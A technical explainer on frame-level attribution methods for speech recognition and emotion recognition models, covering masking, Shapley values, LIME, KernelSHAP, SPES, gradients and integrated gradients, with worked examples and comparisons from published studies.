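# Frame-level attribution in speech and emotion recognition: finding which parts of the audio drive a prediction

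## What is scored: audio frames, model outputs and the question asked

Speech recognition converts recorded speech into text, and speech emotion recognition labels a recording as angry, sad, neutral and so on. Neural networks do both, but they perform too many internal operations for anyone to work out from those operations why a recording led to a given word or label. Attribution methods partly explain this by giving each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to one chosen output. The set of scores is called an attribution. When the parts are short slices of audio, the scores form a curve along the recording that is higher where the sound contributed more to the output.

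An attribution curve can be interpreted only once someone has specified which model output it concerns, what counts as a part of the audio, and what replaces a part when it is removed. These choices are easy to leave to a software library's defaults, but they affect the result. Two curves for the same recording and model can look quite different and both be right, because they measure different things.

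### From sound wave to output

Speech systems commonly store each second of sound as 16,000 readings of air pressure, called samples, which together form the waveform. Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI, first turns the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid of how much energy the sound has at each time and frequency. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a computation that measures the energy in 80 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window, then moves the window forward by 10 milliseconds and repeats. Each column of the grid is a frame. One second of speech becomes about 100 frames, or 8,000 numbers, and neighbouring frames share 15 milliseconds of sound.

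The first half of the network, the encoder, halves the time resolution to 50 vectors per second, one for every 20 milliseconds of audio. Its later layers mix these vectors, so each one also holds information from elsewhere in the recording. A score for the thirtieth vector is therefore only loosely a score for the sound at that moment.

The second half, the decoder, writes the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It draws on both the tokens already written and the encoded audio, which it accesses through cross-attention, a set of weights over the encoded time steps. After "turn up the bedroom", a decoder could make a fair guess at "heat" from the text alone.

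An emotion classifier has no such loop and makes a single decision about the entire utterance, whereas the recogniser makes a string of decisions, most of them tied to a particular stretch of sound. Many emotion classifiers start from wav2vec 2.0, a network that Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained on unlabelled speech. It takes in the raw samples and produces about 49 vectors a second. It first computes each vector from 400 samples (25 milliseconds), then combines it with context from the whole recording. *Emotion Recognition from Speech Using Wav2vec 2.0 Embeddings* (2021) describes classifiers that use these vectors as input. A small network on top, the classification head, typically pools the vectors into one and outputs a probability for each emotion.

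### The target score

An attribution method needs a single number to explain, the target score. For a classifier this is usually the probability of one class. Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, silenced the words of an utterance one at a time and took the drop in that probability as the word's score:

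score of a word = P(class | full recording) − P(class | recording with the word silenced)

Their classifier extracts an action, an object and a location from a spoken command. "Turn up the bedroom heat" therefore has three target scores, and three attributions:

| Target score | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| action = increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
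| object = heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| location = bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

The word "up" has the highest score in the first row and a score near zero in the other two, so it has no single importance to this model. Each score comes from a separate removal and the effects overlap, so the scores are not shares of a total. In the last row they add up to more than 1.4, even though a probability cannot fall by more than 1.

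For a recogniser, the natural target is the probability of one token. A reader usually wants to know about words, which may consist of several tokens. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Unheard Alternative* that multiplying the token probabilities is not quite enough, because the sequence may be the start of a longer word, as in "heat" and "heater". Their word probability also includes the probability that a new word or a punctuation mark follows. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Phonetics*, instead make one map per token and keep the highest value among the word's tokens at each point of the spectrogram.

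SPES, a method for speech recognisers and translators introduced by Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), measures how far masking shifts the model's probabilities over the entire vocabulary, rather than for a single token. This measure did better than the single token's probability in their own tests. But it is never negative, so it cannot distinguish sound that supported the token from sound that counted against it.

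The question changes again when the target score compares two words. "Why did the model write *heat*?" and "Why did it write *heat* rather than *heap*?" sound alike, and the evidence for them lies in different places. Write p for a probability with the full audio and p′ for the same probability after masking, t for the word written and f for the alternative. Conti and colleagues set three scores side by side:

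- ordinary: p(t) − p′(t)
- difference: [p(t) − p′(t)] − [p(f) − p′(f)]
- relative: p(t) / [p(t) + p(f)] − p′(t) / [p′(t) + p′(f)]

In an invented example, the model gives "heat" 0.600 and "heap" 0.006. Masking the vowel, which the two words share, divides both values by six, to 0.100 and 0.001. Masking the final consonant lowers "heat" to 0.500 and raises "heap" to 0.100.

| Masked sound | Ordinary | Difference | Relative |
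|---|---|---|---|
| vowel | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| final consonant | 0.100 | 0.194 | 0.157 |

The two words differ in the consonant, and only the relative score ranks it highest. The difference score was meant to be contrastive, but the alternative's probability is so small to begin with that it barely affects the sum. The same thing happened with real speech, in a test of translation from English where a speaker says "I was curious" and the target language requires either a masculine or a feminine adjective. For French, the maps from the difference score correlated at 0.93 with the ordinary maps, and those from the relative score at 0.33.

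### The unit of audio

An attribution method can score samples, frames, phonemes (the individual speech sounds of a language), words or fixed-length slices. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) compared several of these in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*. When they masked the waveform, they used segments no shorter than 10 milliseconds to limit the computation.

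A word can be scored by averaging the scores of small slices within it or by masking the whole word at once, but these methods measure different quantities. For example, if any half of a 100-millisecond vowel is enough to identify it, masking any single 10-millisecond slice changes nothing, so the average score is zero. Masking the whole vowel removes the evidence and produces a large score.

In *Explainability for Speech Models*, Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) argue for scoring the smallest units first and grouping them afterwards. Nobody knows in advance whether a recogniser relies on intervals shorter or longer than a word, and a mask cut to word borders builds in an answer. Pastor and colleagues prefer to start with words, because laypeople find scores on samples or spectrograms hard to interpret. The first argument is stronger on bias, but the vowel example shows that very small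 masks can miss evidence that is plainly there when the signal is redundant. Masking small units in random combinations, as SPES does, is one way around this problem.

Matching frames to words requires knowing when each word was spoken. Forced alignment uses a recording and its known transcript to find where each word or phoneme begins and ends. In *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026*, McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues (2026) describe the Montreal Forced Aligner, which they develop, as the most widely used tool. It uses a pronunciation dictionary to turn the transcript into a sequence of phonemes, then uses a statistical model of how each phoneme sounds to find the most probable alignment of that sequence with the frames. They report mean boundary errors below 15 milliseconds on English, Japanese and Korean.

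Other aligners are less precise. Some newer ones reuse recognisers trained with CTC (connectionist temporal classification), a method that trains a model to output characters in the right order but doesn't constrain their exact timing. Zolkepli (2026), in *Where Words Begin and End*, checked one such model against human labels on clean read speech. The model placed word starts a median of 33 milliseconds late and word ends 26 milliseconds early. These errors are about three frames at each edge, enough to put part of a word's opening consonant in the gap before it. WhisperX, which Pastor and colleagues use when a recording has no word times, is also a CTC-based aligner. The aligner described in *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) predicts the start and end of each word directly, but in steps of 80 milliseconds, or eight spectrogram frames.

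Human labels of word boundaries are not exact either. Zolkepli cites a finding that four transcribers of conversational English agreed exactly on 43% of word boundaries and placed them 26 milliseconds apart on average. So a peak one or two frames outside a word is not evidence that the model used sound from outside the word.

### The baseline input

Measuring what a stretch of sound contributed means comparing the recording with a version that lacks it. Something has to replace the missing sound, and this "empty" reference is called the baseline input. Shen and colleagues, like many others, use silence. Morais and Fuentes (2025), in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, also set masked audio to zero, but they name white noise and the average of neighbouring segments as alternatives. They treat the right choice as an open problem because the replacement should be neutral.

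The meaning of zero depends on how the audio is represented. In a waveform, it means silence. SPES masks spectrograms that its developers normalise for each utterance, so zero is the average energy of that utterance. Whisper's spectrograms have a mean of about zero over the whole training collection, so zero is closer to the level of typical audio. Two people who both set the masked part to zero may therefore have compared the sound with quite different things.

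Silence is not always neutral either. Pauses are part of how a person speaks, and an emotion classifier may have learned to associate them with sadness or hesitation. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper to output a special marker for segments without speech, so it has a learned response even to an entirely silent input. The next section covers practical ways of masking and how they affect the scores.

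### What "textual" and "acoustic" can mean

Researchers often want to know whether a prediction came from text or from sound. That question has at least three meanings in this literature, and a finding about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

In a recogniser, "textual" evidence is the preceding text and "acoustic" evidence is the audio. SPES produces two maps for every token, one over the spectrogram and one over the earlier tokens. Evidence counted as textual can still originate in the audio. If "bedroom" supports "heat" in a transcript, the support counts as text, although "bedroom" came from the audio. In *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) study models that describe videos with sound, and split each generated word's score among video, audio, prompt and previously generated text. They assign each contribution to the position from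 which the model drew it, and warn that an earlier word's position may carry information about an earlier sound.

In an emotion model, the contrast is between lexical content (what is said) and vocal manner (pitch, loudness, speed, pauses and voice quality). No choice of time slices will separate the two, because they occur at the same moments in the audio. Silencing "heat", for example, removes both the word and the irritation in the speaker's voice. Other experiments can separate them. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings in which actors speak neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotions, and gives the same models the transcript, the audio, or both. Pastor and colleagues alter the pitch or speed of a whole recording and average the change in the class probability. The resulting score measures the effect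 of pitch or speed, but doesn't show when in the utterance it mattered.

Audio language models, which are large language models that accept sound as well as text, add a third contrast, between the written prompt and the sound. Morais and Fuentes gave two of these models multiple-choice questions about music and masked parts of both the question and the recording. Audio accounted for 21 to 23% of the total contribution in Qwen-Audio and 47 to 50% in MU-LLaMA. The rest came from the wording of the question, not from any words in the recording. The method cuts the recording into as many segments as the question has tokens, so longer questions give shorter segments. A ten-second clip with a 100-token question is cut into 100-millisecond segments. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) instead divides the prompt into groups of tokens to find where in a question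 such as "What is the gender of the speaker in the speech?" the model brings in information from the audio.

All three contrasts can apply to one prediction. An audio language model that answers a written question about a spoken complaint can use the speaker's words, the prompt and the part of its answer it has already generated, so "the model relies on text" could refer to any of them.

### Why speech is harder than images or text

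Attribution methods were first developed on images and written text. A written sentence is already divided into words, and a viewer can immediately see that a highlighted patch of pixels is a dog's ear. Speech is continuous and has no ready-made units, and few people can recognise a vowel in a spectrogram, let alone in a waveform.

The large number of values makes attribution difficult. A few seconds of audio contain tens of thousands of samples, and neighbouring samples are strongly correlated, so the effect of any single one is tiny and noisy. Shen and colleagues suspect that this is why fine-grained scores agreed so poorly between training runs in their experiments. Trying every combination of masked parts is also impractical, since 100 frames have 2^100 possible combinations. Images share this problem, but they usually have a fixed size. Recordings vary in length, and a number of segments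 that suits a two-second command is too coarse for a long sentence.

The outputs also vary, since a classifier picks one label from a short list while a recogniser picks from thousands of tokens at every step. When masking changes an early word in a transcript, later words may change too. The result can be a synonym, an unrelated phrase or a transcript of a different length, which makes it hard to tell whether the word under study has been preserved.

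### Terms for judging an attribution

Faithfulness is how accurately the scores reflect what the model used, and plausibility is how convincing they look to a person. The high score of "up" for the action "increase" is plausible, but a poor method could produce a plausible map even if the model used some other cue. Repeatability, which Shen and colleagues call reliability, is whether repeating the measurement under similar conditions gives the same scores. They test it by comparing scores across copies of a model that differ only in the random seed of their final training.

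Word error rate measures the quality of a transcript by dividing the number of wrong, missing and added words by the number of words in the correct version. If a recogniser transcribes "turn up the bedroom heat" as "turn up bedroom seat", one of the five words is missing and one is wrong, so the rate is 40%. The measure also counts harmless differences of style as errors. Radford and colleagues saw the rate fall by up to half on some datasets after they standardised the formatting of the texts.

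The deletion test checks faithfulness by removing the highest-scored parts of the audio first and measuring how fast the output gets worse. Fucci and colleagues test SPES this way, removing the most salient 5% of the spectrogram, then the next 5%, and so on. A steep early rise in word error rate counts in the method's favour, though the test has weaknesses.

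## Scoring segments by masking them

The most direct way to find out what a segment of audio contributes is to remove it and run the model again. This requires no access to the model's internals, so it works even on a commercial recogniser that returns only a transcript. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 published explanation methods work this way. The methods differ in which score they measure, what baseline input replaces the removed part, and how they turn the measured changes into a result for each part.

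### Masking one segment at a time

The simplest version, which Pastor and colleagues apply to the words of an utterance, cuts the recording into n segments and runs the model n + 1 times, once on the full recording and once with each segment silenced in turn. A segment's score is the drop in the target score when that segment is silenced.

In the following invented example, a classifier gives a two-second recording a probability of 0.80 for "angry", and a user masks 400 milliseconds at a time.

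| Masked segment | P(angry) after masking | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.86 | −0.06 |

Segment 2 matters most. Segment 5 has a negative score because the classifier is more confident of anger without it. Segment 3's score is ambiguous because the classifier may have ignored the segment, or the segment may have supplied evidence that other segments also contain. If the same classifier gives a silent recording a 0.10 probability of anger, then the sound as a whole raised the probability by 0.70. The five scores add up to only 0.45, so the remaining 0.25 is not attributed to any segment.

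Splitting audio only by time works well enough for one speaker in a quiet room, but not when several sounds occur at once. *audioLIME* (2020) points out that overlapping sounds do not hide each other as objects in a photograph do, and that one sound can occupy several separate areas of a spectrogram. It therefore uses software to separate a music recording into sources, such as voice and instruments, and masks those.

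### When either of two cues is enough

Suppose a speaker shouts at the start and end of an otherwise calm sentence. An idealised classifier outputs 1 for "angry" if its input contains at least one shout, and 0 otherwise. Masking either shout alone leaves the output at 1 because the other remains, so both shouts score 0, the same as the calm words. The curve of scores is flat even though the shouts alone determined the output. Covert and colleagues describe the general problem that removing parts individually can give near-zero scores to correlated parts that matter a great deal together.

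Shapley values avoid this by also measuring what a segment adds when other segments are missing. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are segments, and the payoff v(S) is the target score when only the segments in the set S are audible. The calculation starts from a fully masked recording, restores the segments one by one in some order, and credits each segment with the rise it causes. A segment's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The first shout gets a credit of 1 in the half of the orders where it comes back before the second, and 0 in the rest. Each shout therefore has a Shapley value of one half, and the calm words have a value of 0.

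As a formula, with N for the set of all n segments:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the segments in S come before segment i. With the two shouts, A and B, and one calm segment, C, shout A raises the output by 1 when nothing else is audible (weight 1/3) and when only C is audible (weight 1/6). It adds nothing once B is audible, so its score is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2.

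Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized Shapley values in machine learning under the name SHAP. They proved that among methods that explain an output as a sum of one score per part, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the model's output, parts absent from the input get 0, and a part's score never falls when the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much in every combination. In the five-segment example, the Shapley values would therefore add up to exactly 0.70.

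They lose some information. If the classifier needed both shouts to output "angry", each would again get one half, even though masking either shout would now change the output. One-at-a-time masking distinguishes this case from the redundant one, as does responsibility, a measure that *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Wu, Bell and Rajan, 2023) borrowed from work on images. A part's responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other parts that must be masked before masking this part changes the output.

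| Score of each shout | Either shout is enough | Both shouts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |

Anyone who computes Shapley values can therefore learn more by also running the n + 1 one-at-a-time tests, which add little to the cost.

### Random masks and a fitted model

Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of segments. Ten segments take 1,024 runs, and each additional segment doubles that number, so in practice people estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

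One option is to sample the orders in which segments are masked. Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, do this for audio language models that answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a dog barked before a door slammed. They zero small windows of the waveform one after another until nothing is left, then restore them, and record each change in the output. Their target score is the model's raw score for "yes" minus that for "no", with the sign reversed if the model answered "no". A positive value for a window therefore means it supported the model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

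The other option is to mask random combinations and fit a simple equation to the results. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, works this way. Each masked version of the recording is a row of ones and zeros, z′, with 1 for an audible segment and 0 for a masked one. The equation is a weighted sum:

g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + … + wₙz′ₙ

LIME chooses the weights w that make g match the real model f as closely as possible, by minimising

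Σ π(z′) [ f(z′) − g(z′) ]² + Ω(g)

where f(z′) is the target score for the masked recording. The factor π(z′) = exp(−D²/σ²) gives more influence to versions close to the original, where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the influence fades. The term Ω penalises complicated explanations; Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of segments with a non-zero weight. The fitted weights w₁ to wₙ are the attribution.

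The choice of π can change the scores considerably. With two shouts there are four possible masks. If all four have equal weight and Ω is zero, the best fit is g = 0.25 + 0.5z′₁ + 0.5z′₂, so each shout scores 0.5. Suppose instead that the full recording has weight 1, each version with one shout masked has weight 0.5, and the version with both masked has weight 0.1. These weights are invented, but they fall with distance as LIME's do. Each shout now scores only 0.2. As the weight of the version with both shouts masked approaches zero, so do both scores, because the output changes only in that version. Covert and colleagues proved more generally that a fit using only the full recording and the versions with one segment masked reproduces one-at-a-time masking. Setting σ too small will therefore produce the flat curve again, despite using thousands of runs.

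KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, keeps the regression, drops Ω and replaces LIME's π with the one weighting that yields Shapley values. For a version with k of n segments audible,

π = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k segments from n. With 10 segments, a version with one audible or one masked segment has a weight of 0.1, and a version with five of each has a weight of 0.0014. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) gives the intuition: a single part's effect is easiest to see when almost everything else is absent or almost everything is present.

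For k = 0 and k = n the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite and the equation must match the model exactly on the fully masked recording and on the full one. These two constraints set w₀ to the output for the masked recording and make the other weights add up to the difference between the two outputs. The equal-weight fit for the shouts violates both constraints because it predicts 0.25 for silence, where the true output is 0, and 1.25 for the full recording, where it is 1. KernelSHAP gives 0 + 0.5z′₁ + 0.5z′₂. The segment scores happen to be the same, but the equation now matches both outputs, so the scores divide up the actual change in output. The constraints guarantee only the total, so with too few masks KernelSHAP can still attribute the change to the wrong segments.

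The number of masks needed for a stable explanation has to be found by experiment. In *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) applied an audio version of LIME to a network that detects singing. They cut 1.6-second excerpts into 10 segments, repeated each explanation five times, and checked whether the same three segments ranked highest each time. The results became stable only at about 50,000 random masks, ten times as many as an earlier, smaller experiment had suggested. But 10 segments allow only 1,024 different masks. Running each of them once would have removed the sampling noise with about a fiftieth as many model runs. Random sampling becomes worthwhile at around 15 or 20 segments.

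### Silence, noise or the average

Mishra and colleagues also tested whether it matters what fills the masked segments. They compared five fillings: zero, the lowest value in the excerpt, the lowest value in the whole dataset, the excerpt's average value, and random noise. In seven of eight example excerpts, no segment appeared in the top three under all five fillings.

To find out which filling gave the most accurate scores, they built excerpts with singing in known places by replacing three of the 10 segments in instrumental music with vocals from the same song. They kept the 656 excerpts in which the network correctly detected singing, and counted how often the three highest-scoring segments were the three with vocals. They left out one filling, the lowest value in the dataset, because it had given unstable results.

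| Filling | All three correct | At least two correct |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the excerpt | 34% | 84% |
| Zero | 24% | 81% |
| Noise | 18% | 80% |
| Lowest value in the excerpt | 7% | 63% |

Random guessing would get all three right in under 1% of excerpts, and at least two right in 18%. All the fillings therefore do better than chance, but the one closest to silence does worst by a wide margin. The network's normalised spectrograms have values below zero, so filling with zero is not the same as silence and can make quiet passages louder.

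The ranking comes from one network and one task, and the test may count some correct attributions as mistakes. The network predicts whether there is singing at the centre of the excerpt and uses the rest as context, so vocals near the edge may have contributed little to the prediction. The result is good evidence that the choice of filling matters, but weaker evidence that the average is the best choice for a speech recogniser.

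Fillings give such different results because the model responds to a masked recording as it would to any new sound. The consonants p, t and k include a brief silence, so a silent gap in the middle of a word can resemble one of them. For example, "slit" with a gap after the s sounds close to "split". The edges of the gap matter too. Pozorski, Muszyński and Ganzha (2026), in *SGPA*, warn that cutting through the transition between two speech sounds creates audible jumps unlike anything in the training data. The measured change then combines the effect of losing the original evidence with the model's response to the artefact, and the two can't be separated from the score alone.

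One remedy is to use a filling that was used in the model's training. Many recognisers are trained on spectrograms with random blocks blanked out, a technique called SpecAugment, so blanking out a block in the same way during attribution gives them a kind of input they were trained on. Another remedy is to replace the segment with realistic alternatives, given the rest of the recording, and average the outputs. Covert and colleagues argue that only this kind of removal is consistent with the laws of probability. However, the score then measures what the segment adds to the rest of the recording. If the rest of the sentence makes a word almost certain, most realistic replacements will contain the same word, and its score will be close to zero however clearly the speaker pronounced it. When neither remedy is available, repeating the attribution with two or three fillings at least shows which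 peaks depend on the choice of filling.

### SPES: masking for recognisers that write token by token

LIME and KernelSHAP need one number per masked recording, but a speech recogniser returns a transcript. Wu and colleagues therefore compared each new transcript with the original and labelled it correct or incorrect. They made 100 masked versions of each recording, zeroing 5% of its 32-millisecond slices at a time, and looked for a small set of slices that was enough to reproduce the transcript. When they counted any changed word as an error, the explanations based on responsibility covered 92% of the audio on average, so they excluded very little of it. Judging transcripts by similarity of meaning, a looser criterion, made the explanations smaller, but those from a different ranking method still covered 56%. One label for a whole transcript also does not show which word a sound supported.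 *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?* (2023) explains the recognition of single phonemes instead.

SPES, from Fucci and colleagues, instead scores the spectrogram separately for each token. It uses the probabilities the recogniser assigns before writing the token, so no one has to decide whether a transcript is still correct. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) calls SPES the state of the art for speech-to-text models.

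The procedure first cuts the spectrogram into patches. An image-processing algorithm groups neighbouring cells with similar energy, so the patches follow shapes in the sound, such as the bands of energy in a vowel. SPES does this three times, with 400, 500 and 600 patches per second of audio. A second of spectrogram has 8,000 cells, so a patch contains 13 to 20 cells on average. The number of patches grows with the length of the recording up to 7.5 seconds and then stays constant. Without this limit, 20,000 masks cover too few of the possible combinations of patches, and the explanations of long recordings get worse.

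SPES then makes 20,000 masked versions of the spectrogram, and each patch has a 50% chance of being masked in each version. Masking sets a patch to zero, the value that SpecAugment used when the recogniser was in training. For each version, the recogniser again predicts the token under study, with the preceding text unchanged. The size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original probabilities P and the new ones P′, summed over every token v in the vocabulary:

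r = Σ P(v) log [ P(v) / P′(v) ]

It is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. Finally, the score of the cell at time t and frequency f is the average divergence over the versions in which that cell was masked:

S(t, f) = Σᵢ rᵢ [ 1 − Mᵢ(t, f) ] / Σᵢ [ 1 − Mᵢ(t, f) ]

Here Mᵢ is 0 where version i is masked and 1 elsewhere. In a hypothetical example, five versions have divergences of 2.0, 0.2, 1.5, 0.1 and 1.9. A cell masked in the first, third and fifth versions has a score of (2.0 + 1.5 + 1.9)/3 = 1.8, while one masked in the second, third and fourth has a score of 0.6.

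Averaging over random combinations also handles redundant cues. Suppose r is 1 when two interchangeable cues are both masked and 0 otherwise. Each cue scores 0.5, because the other is also masked in half of the versions where it is masked. An irrelevant cell scores 0.25, because both cues are masked in a quarter of the versions regardless of that cell. Since irrelevant sound does not score zero, only differences between raw scores are meaningful.

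SPES scores the preceding text in a separate run, replacing earlier tokens with zeros in 2,000 random combinations. Masking sound and text together worked much worse in validation. SPES then standardises the sound and text maps separately, giving each the same mean and spread, and rescales both to a common range from 0 to 1. Fucci and colleagues interpret the result as the relative importance of sound and text. But standardising the maps separately removes the overall size of each effect, so a high value mainly shows that a part stands out from the rest of its own map.

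They ran the deletion test on recordings of English talks. The deletion score is the area under the curve of word error rate, capped at 100, as more of the sound is removed, so a higher score is better for transcription. They also measured size, which is lower when fewer cells have high scores. One baseline masks single cells instead of patches. The other, Bubble Noise, covers the spectrogram with noise except in randomly placed ellipses.

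| Method | Deletion score (higher is better) | Size (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SPES | 92.54 | 29.71 |
| … with one patch scale instead of three | 92.22 | 29.94 |
| … with the same number of patches for any length | 92.37 | 30.45 |
| … with a regular grid instead of clusters | 90.73 | 33.31 |
| … with the token's probability instead of the divergence | 87.44 | 29.85 |
| Single cells | 71.39 | 47.85 |
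| Bubble Noise | 65.02 | 36.92 |

Replacing the divergence has the largest effect, worsening the deletion score by 5.1 points. Removing clustering worsens it by only 1.8 points, though the maps become 12% larger. Using three scales instead of one adds almost nothing. Even a plain grid beats single-cell masking by 19 points, although Fucci and colleagues call the shape of the patches crucial. Most of the gain over single-cell masking seems to come from masking neighbouring cells together, whatever the shape of the group. Masking cells one by one reveals little because a recogniser can fill in isolated missing cells from their neighbours.

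The comparison with Bubble Noise is uneven because that method is slow and had only 1,000 masks, against 20,000 for SPES. With 1,000 masks each, SPES's lead shrinks from 27.5 points to 10.2. It rises to 14.7 if SPES uses much larger patches, 20 to 60 per second, which also gives the most compact maps. The test may also favour SPES somewhat because it removes sound by setting it to zero, as SPES does, whereas Bubble Noise computes its scores with noise.

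For translation into German and Spanish, removing audio lowers the quality measure, so lower deletion scores are better. SPES scored 2.34 for German and 2.45 for Spanish, while the baselines scored between 8.79 and 13.01.

### The number of model runs

The amount of computation masking needs depends mostly on the number of segments. For Shapley values from sampled orders, the table uses 10 random orders, the library default that Morais and Fuentes use. In each order, every segment is masked and then restored.

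| Segments | One at a time | Shapley, 10 sampled orders | Shapley, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 140 | 128 |
| 50 | 51 | 1,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 150 | 151 | 3,000 | about 10⁴⁵ |

SPES needs 22,000 masks for sound and text together, and its running time grows with the square of the recording's length. This is feasible for the 113-million-parameter recogniser in the experiments but much less practical for an audio language model with billions of parameters.

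The most effective saving is to score fewer, larger units. Three seconds of speech can become more than 150 encoded time steps in an audio language model, but might contain only seven to ten words. Pozorski and colleagues therefore treat each word as one player. Their pipeline takes the transcript and uses a CTC-based aligner to estimate where each character begins and ends. It then looks near each estimated boundary for a better place to cut, choosing the point with the lowest value of

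0.8 × energy + 0.2 × spectral change

where spectral change is how much the spectrum differs from one frame to the next. This usually moves the cut into a pause or another quiet, steady moment, where masking should produce fewer artefacts. Finally the pipeline merges the characters into words, and silence replaces whichever words are missing from a given combination.

They tested this on LFM2-Audio, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 100 short prompts read by a speech synthesiser in a male and a female voice. For the female voice, the number of model runs per prompt fell from 2,552 to 59, a 43-fold reduction, and the time on a consumer graphics card fell from 30 minutes to about one. The number of runs the estimator uses grows with the square of the number of players, so going from about 50 encoded units to about seven words explains a reduction of this size. Seven words have only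 128 subsets, so computing exact Shapley values at the same speed would take less than two and a half minutes, and sampling is hardly necessary for prompts this short.

Pozorski and colleagues showed that scoring word segments takes less computation, but they did not show that the scores are more faithful. With word segments, the most important fifth of the units held a larger share of the total score, but having fewer units produces that effect by itself. They did not run a deletion test. Shen and colleagues provide some independent support for word units. They found standard attribution methods generally unreliable on speech, except when they masked whole words in tasks that depend on words. Scoring by word needs a transcript, and it cannot show which part of a word mattered.

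Other ways to reduce the number of model runs have other drawbacks. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), which studies recognisers that combine sound with video of the lips, masks encoded vectors instead of the recording when the model has a separate encoder, so the encoder processes the recording only once. But the encoder has already mixed information across the vectors, so masking one does not fully remove the sound at that moment. For audio language models, *What Did the MLLM Hear?* (2026) masks only frequency bands and takes the position in time from relevance scores computed inside the model. This requires far fewer masks than masking thousands of time-frequency patches, but the resulting map combines two separate measurements, and the specific patch it highlights has never itself been masked.

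## Scoring frames from inside the model: gradients, relevance propagation and attention

Masking needs only the model's outputs, but it can take thousands of runs. Someone who also has the model's weights can score every frame in one or a few passes, because the weights determine exactly how the input led to the output. But that computation involves millions of multiplications, and there is more than one reasonable way to trace a frame's contribution back through them.

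### Gradients

A gradient is a slope: how fast the target score changes when one input value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Deep-learning software already computes gradients to train networks, starting at the output and working back layer by layer with the chain rule. One ordinary run and one backward pass therefore give the slopes for all 8,000 values in a second of Whisper's spectrogram. The simplest saliency map is the size of each slope:

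A(t, f) = |∂S / ∂x(t, f)|

Here S is the target score and x(t, f) is the energy at time t and frequency f. A variant called gradient × input multiplies the signed slope by x(t, f), so the score for each point also reflects how much energy was there.

Both assume that the slope at the recording itself reflects what the sound contributed. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give a small network for which this is false. Its output is

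f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

Let x₁ and x₂ be the loudness of the two shouts in the earlier masking example. When both are present, at (1, 1), the sum is 2, but the model caps its output at 1. Making either shout slightly softer doesn't change the output, so both gradients are zero, and so is gradient × input for each shout. Masking one shout at a time also gives scores of zero.

Gradients also shrink when a recogniser is confident. The gradient of a token's probability p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.001 when p is 0.999. This factor is the same for every frame, so it does not change the ranking of frames within one token's map. But the sizes of two tokens' maps are comparable only if the maps use the gradient of the raw score from which the model computes the probability.

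### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with plateaus by averaging the slope along the way from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

With silence, (0, 0), as the baseline for the two shouts, the path passes through the points (α, α), where the output is min(1, 2α). The slope with respect to each input is 1 until α reaches one half and 0 afterwards, so it averages one half. Each input changes by 1 along the path, and multiplying that change by the average slope gives each shout a score of one half.

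The two scores add up to 1, which is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). This property, called completeness, holds for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere. Software replaces the integral with a sum over m points on the path, and completeness provides a check on that sum, because if the scores do not add up, m is too small. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

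Shapley values also give each shout one half, but they can differ from integrated gradients. For f = min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. Shapley values give x₁ and x₂ one half each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

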